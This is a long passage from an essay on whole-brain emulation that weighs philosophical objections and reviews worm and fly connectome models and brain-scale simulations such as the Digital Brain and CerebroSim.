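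*The difficult legacy of Turing's wager* (Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues, 2017) uses this to argue for pessimism about modelling the brain. The brain receives tens of thousands of inputs from sensory receptors and performs much more complicated calculations than Turing's program, so Thwaites and colleagues expect its calculations to take even longer to work out. Turing was instead answering the claim that people can't be machines because no set of rules covers everything they do. His program showed that a system can follow exact rules that nobody could find by watching it.

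His challenge doesn't allow anyone to open the machine. An engineer who could read the computer's memory could copy the program to an identical machine and get the right answer for every number, without working out what the calculation was. Brain emulation aims to do something similar. Thwaites and colleagues accept that measurements inside the brain narrow the search, but they think the number of possible equations remains unimaginably vast. The most requested search terms in the Kymata Atlas, a Cambridge database of equations for brain processes, include "morality", "consciousness" and "ego", which nobody has managed to put into an equation.

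However, an emulation needs equations for neurons and synapses, not for morality. If those equations are right and the scan is good enough, the original's moral views will be copied along with everything else.

The scan alone doesn't provide those equations. The engineer can copy the Manchester program because people designed the computer and know what each instruction does. Nobody designed neurons, so researchers have to work out from experiments how each type turns its inputs into outputs. This is Turing's problem on a much smaller scale. Researchers can isolate a cell, choose its inputs and compare it with others of the same type, but they also have to estimate quantities that the scan doesn't show, such as the strengths of individual synapses. A structural scan therefore removes much of the difficulty, but not all of it. Thwaites and colleagues say that the wager makes modelling the brain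 time-consuming, not impossible. If they are right, emulation may be a long way off, but that is no reason to think a finished emulation would be less intelligent than its original.

### Understanding and consciousness

In John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Some critics replied that a program which simulated every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain would understand the language. Searle responded by imagining a system of water pipes in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in the speaker's brain. A man opens and closes valves according to instructions, and a correct Chinese answer comes out. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and concludes that copying the pattern of firing leaves out whatever in the brain produces understanding.

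The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system. No single neuron understands Chinese either, so we can't infer from his ignorance that the whole system doesn't understand it. Searle answered that the man could memorise the system and do all the work in his head, and still not understand a word. Searle's opponents say the man would then be running a second mind that did understand, even though he didn't.

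Whoever is right, Searle's example assumes that the answers are correct. An emulation of this kind could translate a contract or pass an exam. Turing considered a similar objection, that a machine might write a sonnet without knowing it had written one. He imagined an oral exam in which the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine replies that the change wouldn't scan. A system that can keep answering like this has every ability we normally test for to find out whether someone understands a poem. If understanding requires something more, lacking it wouldn't affect the system's work.

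Integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, explicitly separates intelligence from consciousness. It identifies consciousness with the power of a physical system, as a whole, to affect its own state in ways that its parts couldn't separately. The theory measures this power with a number called Φ. Φ depends on how the pieces of hardware act on each other, so two machines running the same program can have different values of Φ. Supporters of the theory expect an emulation on a conventional computer to have almost no consciousness, because the computer's transistors aren't connected the way neurons are.

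The theory also allows two systems to behave identically when only one of them is conscious. Engineers can replace a network that has feedback loops with a longer one that has none. For a limited number of steps, the second network gives the same outputs for the same inputs, but its Φ is zero. So even if the theory is true, an emulation with no inner life could be as capable as its original.

In 2025, the neuroscientist Anil Seth defended a form of biological naturalism in which consciousness probably depends on properties of living things. A computer's software can be separated from its hardware, but a neuron's signalling can't be separated in the same way from the chemistry that keeps the neuron alive. Seth also stresses that simulating something doesn't usually produce it, as when a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet.

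This may be the right way to think about consciousness, but intelligence seems to be different. If a simulated accountant adds up a column of figures correctly, the total is correct, and a simulated chess player can beat a real one. Seth himself argues that intelligence and consciousness can occur separately. If he is right about living cells, an emulation may be harder to build, since a model might have to include metabolism to get the signalling right. The debate also matters for whether an emulation could suffer. But none of these three views gives a reason to expect a faithful emulation to perform tasks badly.

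### Mandelbaum's dilemma

Mandelbaum's *Everything and More* comes closest to turning doubts about consciousness into doubts about intelligence. He assumes for the sake of argument that mental events are physical and that a computer can in principle compute everything neurons do, so his argument doesn't rely on Penrose. He then asks which properties of the brain a copy would need.

Part of his answer is that connectomes omit neuromodulators, electrical connections between neurons, and hormones from the adrenal glands and sex organs. Testosterone, for example, is linked to aggression.

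The rest of his answer comes from theories of consciousness. In the higher-order thought theory, a mental state is conscious when the person has a thought about it. In the global workspace theory, a state is conscious when many other processes, such as reasoning and speech, can use it. Both theories define consciousness by what a state does, so in principle an emulation could have it. Ned Block defends the biological theory, in which consciousness depends on our particular neural hardware.

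One of Block's arguments relies on an experiment in which George Sperling briefly showed people three rows of four letters. When a cue afterwards indicated which row to report, they could name three or four letters from it, whichever row it was. Without a cue, they could name only three or four of the twelve. Block infers that they consciously saw all the letters but could access only a few, so being conscious can't be the same as being available for report. Other philosophers dispute this interpretation. Block's second argument is that nobody can explain how brain activity could be identical to an experience, and that the rival theories can't account for this gap. Mandelbaum doubts that this second argument helps Block, since the biological theory seems to face the same gap. He claims only that the biological theory remains a serious possibility.

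The evidence from chemistry supports only the side of his dilemma that places the relevant functions below the level of the neuron, not the idea that serotonin itself is needed for consciousness. If serotonin matters because it changes how neurons respond, a model can include that function.

Mandelbaum extends his argument about motivation to beliefs. Many philosophers think beliefs are partly defined by how they combine with desires to cause action, so an emulation without desires might have no beliefs either, and nothing to reason with. Some also think a real belief has to matter to its owner, so that contrary evidence hurts and may even strengthen the belief. Without these states, he says, emulations would just be "giant calculators" that nobody knew how to control.

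This is a good objection to a model that copies only the wiring, but it is much weaker against a faithful emulation, which would defend its opinions as stubbornly as the original person did. A philosopher could refuse to call these opinions beliefs because they lacked feeling, but the emulation would still reason from them and act on them. Mandelbaum sometimes infers too quickly that an uploaded mind would lack whatever a connectome lacks, although Sandberg and Bostrom's plan includes more than a connectome.

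His argument is stronger against emulation's appeal as a shortcut. Emulation appeals because builders would need to understand only the brain's components, not the whole mind. That appeal would certainly shrink, because builders would have to measure and understand many more components, but they still wouldn't need a theory of how those components together produce a mind.

### Does an emulation need a body?

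The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people are intelligent because they have bodies, needs and a practical familiarity with the world. People stand at a comfortable distance in conversation without applying a rule, and probably couldn't state one. Dreyfus was criticising researchers who tried to build intelligence out of explicit facts and rules. An emulation would instead copy the brain of someone who already had the skill.

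Turing agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every situation, such as what to do if a traffic light shows red and green together. But he distinguished these rules from "laws of behaviour", the laws of nature that govern a person's body. An emulation needs only the laws of behaviour. Dreyfus's observation about skill still applies, though, because a copied pianist can't play without something that works like hands.

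Evan Thompson and Diego Cosmelli develop the point by asking what it would take to keep a brain conscious in a vat. The vat would have to supply blood and hormones, respond to the brain's attempts to regulate its body, and send sensory signals that changed in the right way when the brain tried to move. They argue that such a vat would amount to a substitute body. An emulation needs no oxygen, but its model neurons would still need the effects of those hormones and signals. Some circuits that control movement are also outside the brain, such as those in a fly's nerve cord.

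This supports the claim that builders must supply some kind of body. Mandelbaum accepts the claim but thinks it adds only a small obstacle. He says that anyone who could copy a whole brain should find it far easier to add inputs, outputs and some objects to interact with. He is probably right about cameras and limbs, but his own example of testosterone shows that the body also affects the brain chemically. A convincing virtual room would not be enough if the emulated brain received no hormones.

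An emulation might not need a complete body. People who lose almost all voluntary movement can still think, and Turing pointed out that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, became well educated because she and her teacher could communicate. But paralysed people still have hearts, hormones and usually sensations, and Keller could touch, taste, smell and move. These cases show that a mind can do without particular senses or movements, but they don't show that it can do without a body altogether.

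The claim that no simulated body could ever be enough is much stronger. A body affects its brain through nerve signals and through chemical and physical changes in the brain's surroundings. If a virtual body had the same effects on the emulated neurons, they should respond as the originals would. Some philosophers hold that the body, or even a phone, is part of a person's mind. If so, builders would have to model that too. A biological naturalist might still insist on a living body, but this would be a reason to doubt that the emulation was conscious, not that it could think through a problem. The practical worry is that an early virtual body would be crude, and that an adult brain with decades of practice controlling one body would suddenly have to control another.

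## What models of worm and fly brains have shown

Researchers can use small animals to test whether a model with the right neurons and synapses would behave like the original. They have already mapped the wiring of a worm and of several flies.

### The roundworm

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. Forty years later, no model does everything the worm does.

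The best current models each cover a different part of the problem. BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, divides each neuron into several compartments and connects the network to a three-dimensional body in a simulated environment. It is the closest of the recent models to an emulation, but *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) points out that the model covers one kind of behaviour and isn't a digital twin of the whole nervous system.

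Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the predictions stay accurate for up to about 20 seconds. The networks leave out what the worm is sensing and how it moves. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) presents a model that predicts the worm's movements from recordings of its neurons. Each experiment records only some of the neurons, so the model treats them as independent of one another once the worm's behaviour is known. This makes the problem manageable, but it doesn't address how the connections between neurons produce the behaviour.

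The map has not been enough, partly because it omits a lot. It shows where the synapses are, but not whether each one excites or inhibits. Most of the worm's neurons send signals that vary smoothly in strength instead of firing spikes. Researchers have measured how activity spreads through the living worm's nervous system, and the wiring predicts it poorly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, take this as a sign that chemical signals outside the synapses are important, which fits Mandelbaum's argument about neuromodulators.

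The worm is good evidence that a wiring diagram alone isn't enough to emulate an animal. It is a less reliable guide to larger brains, which depend much more on spikes.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

Shiu and his co-authors had more success with the fruit fly. They built a model of 127,400 neurons from FlyWire, a connectome of one adult fly's brain with about 50 million synapses. The model's neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons.

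Each one is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, a simple kind of point neuron. Its voltage rests at −52 millivolts. Incoming spikes push the voltage up or down, and between spikes it leaks back towards rest. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to −52 and ignores its inputs for 2.2 milliseconds. In symbols, neuron *i* has a voltage *v* and an input *g*, which change as follows:

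d*v*ᵢ/d*t* = (*g*ᵢ − (*v*ᵢ − *V*_rest)) ÷ 20 ms,  d*g*ᵢ/d*t* = −*g*ᵢ ÷ 5 ms

When neuron *j* fires, the input to neuron *i* jumps 1.8 milliseconds later by

*w* = ± (number of synapses from *j* to *i*) × 0.275 mV

The sign depends on neuron *j*'s neurotransmitter, which software predicts from the microscope images. The team fitted only one number, the 0.275, which is the same for every synapse in the brain, and took the others from earlier studies. Under these equations, a single synapse raises the voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts, so a resting neuron fires only if roughly 160 excitatory synapses are active at once.

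No neurons fire in the model brain until some are switched on. Shiu and colleagues switched on its sugar-sensing neurons and checked whether MN9, a motor neuron that helps a fly extend its proboscis to eat, also fired. With the sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second, MN9 fired in every run. When the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 run out of 100.

To compare the model with living flies, the researchers genetically modified flies so that light would activate one type of neuron at a time, and tested 106 types. The model predicted that activating 11 of these types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did.

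Of the 164 predictions the team could check, 91 per cent were right. This figure slightly overstates the model's predictive power, because most neurons have nothing to do with the proboscis. Answering "no effect" for all 106 types in one experiment would have been right 87 per cent of the time. Without that experiment, the model's score falls to 84 per cent. The model's more impressive result was finding 10 of the 14 types that did have an effect, with only one false alarm.

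The model also made correct predictions that contradicted what researchers expected. Earlier work suggested that one group of taste neurons, labelled Ir94e, attracts flies to weak salt. The model predicted that these neurons would discourage feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from eating very sweet food. In the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae, the model predicted that one group of touch neurons would barely activate a cell that they connect to directly.

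These results count against the pessimism of Turing's wager. The team copied the connections and gave every neuron the same simple equation. They wrote no rule for feeding, yet the circuit responds to sugar much as a fly's does.

The model's mistakes have identifiable causes. Its neurons are silent at rest, so inhibiting them has no effect, and the model mispredicts what some inhibitory neurons do. It also missed Usnea, a cell type that flies need for normal feeding. Usnea appears to depend on neuropeptides, a class of slow chemical messengers. When Shiu and colleagues disabled a gene needed to make them in Usnea alone, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been switched off. The model leaves out neuropeptides, electrical synapses, hunger and the shapes of neurons, and the team doesn't expect its exact firing rates to be right.

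### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain. Its video shows a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean itself and then eating. The brain in the video is based on the 2024 model by Philip Shiu, who is now the company's head of engineering.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how it works. The team joined the brain model to an existing model of the fly's visual system and to NeuroMechFly, a virtual body with 87 joints. The programs run in a loop:

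1. Virtual food or dust activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model calculates its response over 15 milliseconds.
3. A program reads the activity of a few output neurons and converts it into commands, such as to turn or speed up.
4. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what it senses, and the loop starts again.

Eon says that 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours.

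The output neurons are mostly descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord. A fly has more than a thousand descending neurons. Eon uses two types for steering, one for forward speed and a few for other actions, along with MN9 for eating. These neurons adjust a walking controller that engineers had already trained to imitate real flies, and none of them moves a leg directly.

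Eon compares this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine. This is a reasonable way to study steering, but the most lifelike thing in the video, the coordination of the six legs, comes from the trained controller and not from the copied brain. The team also chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body. The visual system is attached, but Eon calls its activity somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does.

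Eon lists many limits to its model. The model has almost no plasticity, so the simulated fly doesn't learn. It largely lacks hormones and internal states such as hunger and arousal, which change how a real fly responds to the same food. It includes only a handful of behaviours and senses. Eon says its results don't prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's whole range of behaviour, and describes the simulated fly as a platform for research and demonstration.

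This description is fair, and it is hard to reconcile with the word "uploaded". Shiu more or less conceded this in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, saying that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. In the same article, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that any random network might produce a walking fly if connected to the body in this way. Eon hasn't published enough detail for others to check whether its model does better than a random network would.

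### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington used a worm's connectome to control a virtual fly. Their paper, *The digital sphinx*, showed that a virtual fly's ability to walk proves little about the brain model controlling it.

They built a network of the worm's 302 neurons, with connection strengths based on synapse counts. The fly body has 148 sensors that report the position and movement of its legs and body. The team connected these at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of what each neuron senses in a real worm. An artificial neural network, the decoder, converts the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at 42 points on the fly's legs. They trained only the decoder, using deep reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for more closely matching the recorded leg movements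 of real flies.

The fly walked realistically, with natural joint movements and the right coordination between its legs. Worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. The worm's network only had to produce activity that varied enough for the decoder to turn it into leg movements.

We can put the lesson in terms of odds. Suppose that you want to know whether a model is faithful, and you see it produce some behaviour. Then

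odds after = odds before × P(behaviour if faithful) ÷ P(behaviour if unfaithful)

If a trained decoder can make the body walk nearly every time, whatever network is behind it, both probabilities are close to 1, so even lifelike walking barely changes the odds. In the sugar experiment, by contrast, MN9 fired in every run with the real connection strengths and in 1 of 100 runs with shuffled ones, a ratio of about 100. That is strong evidence that the real strengths matter, though it doesn't rule out other errors in the model.

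The journal eLife published the paper with three reviews. The reviewers support its warning but criticise the argument for it. The first reviewer thinks the challenge to Eon is justified but says the paper itself lacks rigour. Brunton and colleagues claim that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well, but they didn't try one. The reviewer suggests replacing the worm's connectome with a shuffled version, a random network or some other simple system. The reviewer also says that copying a short stretch of movement may be easy for any model, that the warning should apply to all heavily trained models, and that the paper neglects decades of work on worms.

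The second and third reviewers question whether the sphinx is as meaningless as its makers say. A worm's crawling and a fly's walking are both rhythmic, so the decoder may have used a real rhythm in the worm's circuits. This objection is plausible, but the paper attributes the rhythm in the worm's neurons to feedback from the stepping legs. The third reviewer also suspects that a worm's connectome would do worse at tasks such as navigating by sight.

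The missing tests matter for the claim that the worm's wiring contributed nothing in particular, but they don't affect the main warning, since one example is enough to show that a body can move convincingly with the wrong brain. The team knew from the start that their model was wrong, because they had used a worm's brain. The third reviewer raises the harder question of how they could have told from the results whether the model was any good if they had used a fly's brain and connected the senses properly.

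### Real wiring against scrambled wiring

In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built FlyGM, a neural network arranged according to the fly's connectome. They trained it to control a virtual fly, first by imitating an existing controller and then by reinforcement learning. They also tested scrambled wiring to see what changed.

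They gave the same training to three other networks. The first had rewired connections, but each neuron kept its number of inputs and outputs. The second had entirely random connections, and the third was a conventional artificial network with more adjustable numbers than FlyGM. The table shows the average error in the fly's direction, in degrees, at the easiest and hardest settings.

| Network | Walking straight at 2 cm/s | Turning sharply at 3 cm/s |
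|---|---|---|
| Real connectome (FlyGM) | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| Rewired connectome | 7.8 | 13.6 |
| Random connections | 12.1 | 125.4 |
| Conventional network | 6.8 | 13.9 |

The real wiring did best at both settings and learned faster. But the rewired and conventional networks could also walk, so walking alone is again weak evidence. The networks differed in how accurately they walked, and the random network lost control only in the sharper turns.

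FlyGM isn't an emulation, though. Training set both the properties of every neuron and the networks that connect the brain to the body. Each neuron's state is made of 32 numbers that don't correspond to anything specific in a real cell. The model also treats glutamate as an excitatory transmitter, although it is inhibitory in parts of the fly's brain. Jin and colleagues report that even a version with no synapse counts or transmitters beat the other networks. The fly's pattern of connections therefore seems a good starting point for learning to control a fly's body, but training can evidently make up for a lot of missing or incorrect biology.

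After the release of a connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, demonstrations spread online in September 2026 of people using it to play the video games Doom and Beat Saber, work in Minecraft and control a robot. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) concludes that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find don't show a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber fly said that it had learned one song and couldn't play others, and that it made little use of what it saw. Mineault considers the connectome irrelevant in other projects, which trained a flexible program on top of it or changed its connection strengths by training.

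### Adding the nerve cord

Eon's fly needed a borrowed walking controller partly because its connectome stopped at the neck. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Nature, 2026) maps the brain and nerve cord of a single female fly together. A team of 155 people spent a combined 39 or so working years correcting the software's tracing of the neurons.

The researchers used the map to estimate how strongly each neuron could influence every other. The neurons that drive a body part, such as the throat, are usually influenced most strongly by sensory neurons in the same part. These local loops work partly by themselves, and longer connections link them into groups for walking, feeding or escape. Two brain regions involved in learning and navigation have only a weak influence on the neurons that drive the body. The paper suggests that these regions supervise particular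 actions and aren't needed for many others. Rachel Wilson, one of the researchers, said in The Transmitter's article *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* that local loops probably drive most actions.

If this is right, a model that reads out a few descending neurons leaves out much of what produces a fly's behaviour. The map has 1,316 descending neurons, more than the 1,031 neurons that drive muscles, glands and organs. It also has 1,849 neurons that carry signals up towards the brain. The map supports the view that an emulation needs something like a body.

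However, these influence scores are calculated from anatomy, and the researchers say they cannot replace experiments. The map is also incomplete, because only 18 per cent of its synapses have an identified neuron on both sides.

Even so, the map made a stricter test possible. In the October 2026 preprint *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues turned the map into a network of 172,433 neurons. They kept the equations and numbers from the 2024 fly model and trained nothing. Two fixed rules connect the network to a virtual body. One makes sensory neurons fire in response to smells and approaching objects. The other converts the firing of leg motor neurons into steps, with some brain neurons adjusting the turns.

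The team put 20 simulated flies through nine arenas that contained 32 odour sources behind walls. The flies reached 95 per cent of the sources with the real wiring and 18 per cent with rewired connections. A fly that wandered at random would have reached about 7 per cent. When the team replayed the successful flies' leg commands with the senses switched off, the flies reached only 2 per cent, so the successful flies had been responding to their surroundings, not just repeating a lucky route.

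This is much better evidence than a lifelike walk, because only the wiring differs between the 95 and 18 per cent results. But the rule for stepping is still hand-written, and the simulated fly succeeds partly for the wrong reasons. Activating a certain steering neuron on one side makes a real fly turn towards that side, but makes the simulated fly turn away from it.

The same team also tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already know. They wrote down the criteria for success beforehand, and seven pathways passed. One that failed was the escape pathway, in which a large neuron called the giant fibre makes the fly jump away from a looming object. In the model, the giant fibre fired but didn't activate the motor neuron for the jump. In a real fly, an electrical synapse connects the two neurons, but the connectome doesn't record electrical synapses. When the team added one by hand,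 the signal reached the motor neuron.

The model was less accurate for smell. In a living fly, an odour activates 5 to 10 per cent of the cells in the mushroom body, where the fly stores memories of smells. In the model, an odour activated 68 per cent, almost the same cells responded to different odours, and the activity continued after the odour had gone. The team fixed most of this by reducing one class of synapses to 15 per cent of their strength. They could then teach the simulated fly to avoid an odour that it used to approach, and it avoided very different odours less. The model showed this one form of learning only after the team had used knowledge of how the real brain behaves to correct it.

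### From insects to people

Insect models make it easier to find out which details an emulation needs. Electrical synapses, background activity, neuropeptides and the correct transmitters have all turned out to matter in flies, and human brains have them too. A human brain model without them would very probably fail in similar ways, and the cause would be much harder to find. The fly models also partly support the basic idea of emulation, because they show that copied parts can produce behaviour that nobody programmed.

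Models of fly brains are still a long way from human intelligence. One reason is that a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. A more important reason is that the fly models do best at things flies hardly have to learn, such as extending the proboscis in response to sugar. Mineault notes that wiring is very similar from one fly to the next and determines much of what the fly does, whereas more depends on learning in the mammalian cortex. A model of a person could reproduce every inborn circuit correctly and still lack things the person had learned, such as French or long division.

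None of these modeling studies tested whether a copy keeps what the original animal learned. Shiu and colleagues took the wiring for their model from one fly and checked its predictions in others. That was a sensible way to study how flies work in general, but it can't show whether the model kept anything particular to the first fly.

A direct test would be to teach a fly to avoid a harmless smell, map its brain, and see whether a model built from the map avoids the smell without further training. This might well fail with present methods, because flies learn to avoid a smell by weakening certain synapses in the mushroom body, and a synapse count may not distinguish a weakened synapse from an unweakened one.

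## What brain-sized simulations lack

Two teams in China have simulated networks with as many neurons as a human brain. Nobody has mapped all the synapses in a human brain, so both teams generated individual connections at random, guided by averages from brain scans. Neither simulation has shown anything like human thought, and the way the teams built them gives no reason to expect it.

### The largest runs and their speeds

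Much of the difficulty in running a large brain model comes from passing signals between neurons. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, estimate that less than a square millimetre of cortex, the brain's outer layer, can produce a billion signals at synapses every second. Each signal between neurons on different processors has to cross the computer's internal network.

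*Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists the speeds of some earlier simulations. A rat-scale network of 58 million neurons took 65 seconds to simulate one second of activity. A network of 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses on Japan's K computer took 41 minutes to simulate one second, or about 1/2,500 of real-time speed.

The Fudan University simulation is far larger, with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*. They call it the Digital Brain and ran it on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs). It runs more slowly when the neurons fire more often, because the computer has to deliver every spike. One second of activity took 65 seconds to simulate when the neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, 79 seconds at 15 times a second, and 119 seconds at 30. The last figure roughly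 matches the 1/120 of real-time speed that Schons gives in his essay. But Golosio and colleagues put the firing rate of cortical neurons at up to about ten spikes a second, so 1/65 is probably the fairer figure.

The newest simulation, *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), has the same number of neurons and about twice as many synapses, 100 trillion. It ran on 18,432 nodes (roughly, individual computers) of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen, and the main calculation took about 2,900 seconds. The paper doesn't state how much brain time was simulated, so readers can't calculate a speed factor from it.

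Feng and colleagues measured how well their program, CerebroSim, uses a bigger machine. The same network ran about 3.8 times as fast on four times as many nodes. The computer sustained 24 quadrillion calculations per second, about a fortieth of what Sandberg and Bostrom thought a spiking model of a human brain would need to run in real time. But their estimate was for a model whose synapses change, and CerebroSim's synapses are fixed.

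More detailed neurons take much more computing power to simulate. Feng and colleagues cite a 2025 simulation of a mouse's whole cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. It used 145,728 nodes, or about 62 neurons per node, whereas CerebroSim fits about 4.7 million neurons on each node. LineShine's nodes are newer, but the difference is so large that most of it must come from the neuron models. The Fugaku neurons are "biophysical", meaning their equations represent more of the cell's electrical machinery. CerebroSim uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, the same simple kind used in the 2024 fly model.

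The work on JUPITER, a supercomputer at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, is still mostly a forecast. Golosio and colleagues extrapolated that a network with the cortex's 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections could run there, although Tangermann wrote in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that they had demonstrated it. The largest network they ran had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, on 1,024 GPUs of a different supercomputer, Leonardo. To estimate the needs of bigger networks, they had four GPUs build their share of the wiring as if thousands of others were building the rest, and measured the memory this took without simulating any neurons firing.

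The same team also ran a model of 32 vision-related areas of a macaque monkey's cortex. The model represents each area with only a one-square-millimetre patch and has 4.1 million neurons in total. It ran about 15 times slower than a living brain.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Source of the wiring | Hardware | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Random, guided by one author's brain scans | 14,012 GPUs | 1/65 to 1/119 |
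| CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Random, guided by brain scans | 18,432 LineShine nodes | Unknown |
| Macaque vision model | 4.1 million | 24 billion | Statistics for each area | 32 GPUs | About 1/15 |
| Cortex-sized network | 20 billion | 100 trillion | Random | JUPITER | Estimated, not run |

### Wiring from averages

To build the Digital Brain, Lu and colleagues scanned the brain of one of their team members with MRI. They divided it into 23,863 small blocks, called voxels, and gave each voxel neurons in proportion to its grey matter. Cortical voxels got about 830,000 neurons on average.

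A second type of scan tracks how water diffuses along the brain's nerve fibres, which indicates roughly how strongly two voxels are connected. The team turned these measurements into probabilities. If a tenth of the fibres leaving voxel A seem to go to voxel B, a simulated neuron in A sends about a tenth of its long-range connections to B, and the computer picks the receiving neurons at random. Connections inside a voxel follow a standard template for the cortex's layers if the voxel is in the cortex, and are random if it isn't.

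The scan found a connection between only 0.72 per cent of voxel pairs, or about four million measured values. The model has more than ten million synapses for each measured value. The measurements also don't show which way a fibre runs between two voxels, although a nerve fibre normally carries spikes in only one direction.

CerebroSim uses a similar method, and one of its memory-saving techniques shows how little information the wiring contains. Storing 100 trillion synapses takes an enormous amount of memory, so Feng and colleagues wrote a program that can discard them. When a neuron fires, the program uses a random number generator to recreate the neuron's synapses, including their targets, strengths and delays. The generator starts from the same seed each time, so it always produces the same synapses.

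This works only because the synapses are random and never change. The description of the wiring is little more than the seed and a table of connection probabilities between about 20,000 voxels. At four bytes per entry, that table would take up about 1.6 gigabytes. Recording the strengths of 100 trillion real synapses would take 100,000 gigabytes, even at one byte each.

Much of what a person knows is probably in the details that the averages leave out. Learning French changes a great many synapses, but it would hardly affect the amount of grey matter in each voxel or the thickness of the fibres between voxels. If the scanned author speaks Chinese, this procedure would not copy that ability into the Digital Brain.

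### What the simulations have been tested on

Lu and colleagues compared the Digital Brain with functional MRI (fMRI) scans of the same author. These scans track blood oxygen, which rises a few seconds after neurons in an area become more active. While he rested, the model's signals had an average correlation of 0.93 with his, where 1 would be a perfect match.

This match is much weaker evidence of fidelity than it sounds, for two reasons. The team used an algorithm that kept adjusting the strengths of the model's synapses to follow the recorded signals, so a good match partly shows that the algorithm works. They also fitted a network of only 200 million neurons with 100 synapses each, and found that larger networks with the same statistics produced very similar signals. Since a network with 430 times too few neurons can give nearly the same result, the match is little evidence that the neurons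 are modeled correctly.

The team also simulated a task in which the author looked at pictures in the scanner and rated how pleasant each one was from 0 to 10, for 30 trials. The model had no eyes, so the team used his scans to infer the input that would make its visual area behave like his, then fed in that input and let the activity spread. The correlation with his brain activity was above 0.98 in the visual area, which the team had fitted, but it averaged 0.53 across the whole brain and 0.35 in the brainstem.

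To get ratings out of the model, the team trained a separate formula on the author's real brain activity and applied it to the model's activity. The predicted ratings had a correlation of 0.575 with his actual ones, which accounts for about a third of the variation, so some information about the pictures spread through the network realistically. But the model did not view or rate the pictures itself, because its input came from a brain that had already seen them and the ratings came from a formula outside the model, much as the decoder in the digital sphinx turned a worm's activity into a fly's steps.

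Feng and colleagues did less testing. They plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons in a normal version of CerebroSim and in a version meant to resemble epilepsy, and described the spikes in the epileptic version as more irregular and clustered. They acknowledged that the output of spiking simulations does not appear to match fMRI signals.

Accuracy over time is another problem. Lu and colleagues updated their simulated neurons once every millisecond. When they used steps a thousand times shorter, the voltages differed by about 5 per cent over one second, and they note that such errors tend to grow. The millisecond steps are accurate enough to match a scanner that takes an image every 0.8 seconds, but it is unknown whether they are accurate enough for a line of thought lasting an hour. They might be, because a model can drift from its original and still behave sensibly, as Turing's example of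 the differential analyser showed.

### Details that may matter

Replacing the random wiring in brain-sized simulations with a real human connectome would greatly improve them, but it wouldn't be enough. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs, and these simulations omit or simplify nearly all the main candidates.

The first thing brain-sized simulations lack is the real strength of each synapse, which matters because learning changes it. CerebroSim draws its strengths at random from a bell curve. In the Digital Brain, neurons of the same type in the same voxel share one distribution of strengths, which the team adjusts to fit the scans. The 2024 fly model did better by counting synapses, but electron microscopes reveal very little about the receptors and other molecules that also affect a synapse's strength. Zanichelli and colleagues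 think expansion microscopy may help, because it can keep molecular labels in the tissue and still show individual synapses.

Cell types matter because different types of neuron respond differently to the same input. The Digital Brain has two types, excitatory and inhibitory, in each of the cortex's main layers and the same two elsewhere, and all its neurons follow the same simple equation. Lu and colleagues list what the model leaves out, including about a dozen important receptors and ion channels, delays at synapses, and firing thresholds that adapt to recent activity.

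A small calculation shows why such properties can be as important as the wiring. Take a group of neurons that excite one another. Let *w* be the strength of their connections, which we know from a perfect connectome, and *g* how strongly the cells respond to each signal, which we don't know. If the group also receives an outside input *I*, its activity *r* settles where

*r* = *I* + *g* × *w* × *r*,  so  *r* = *I* ÷ (1 − *g* × *w*)

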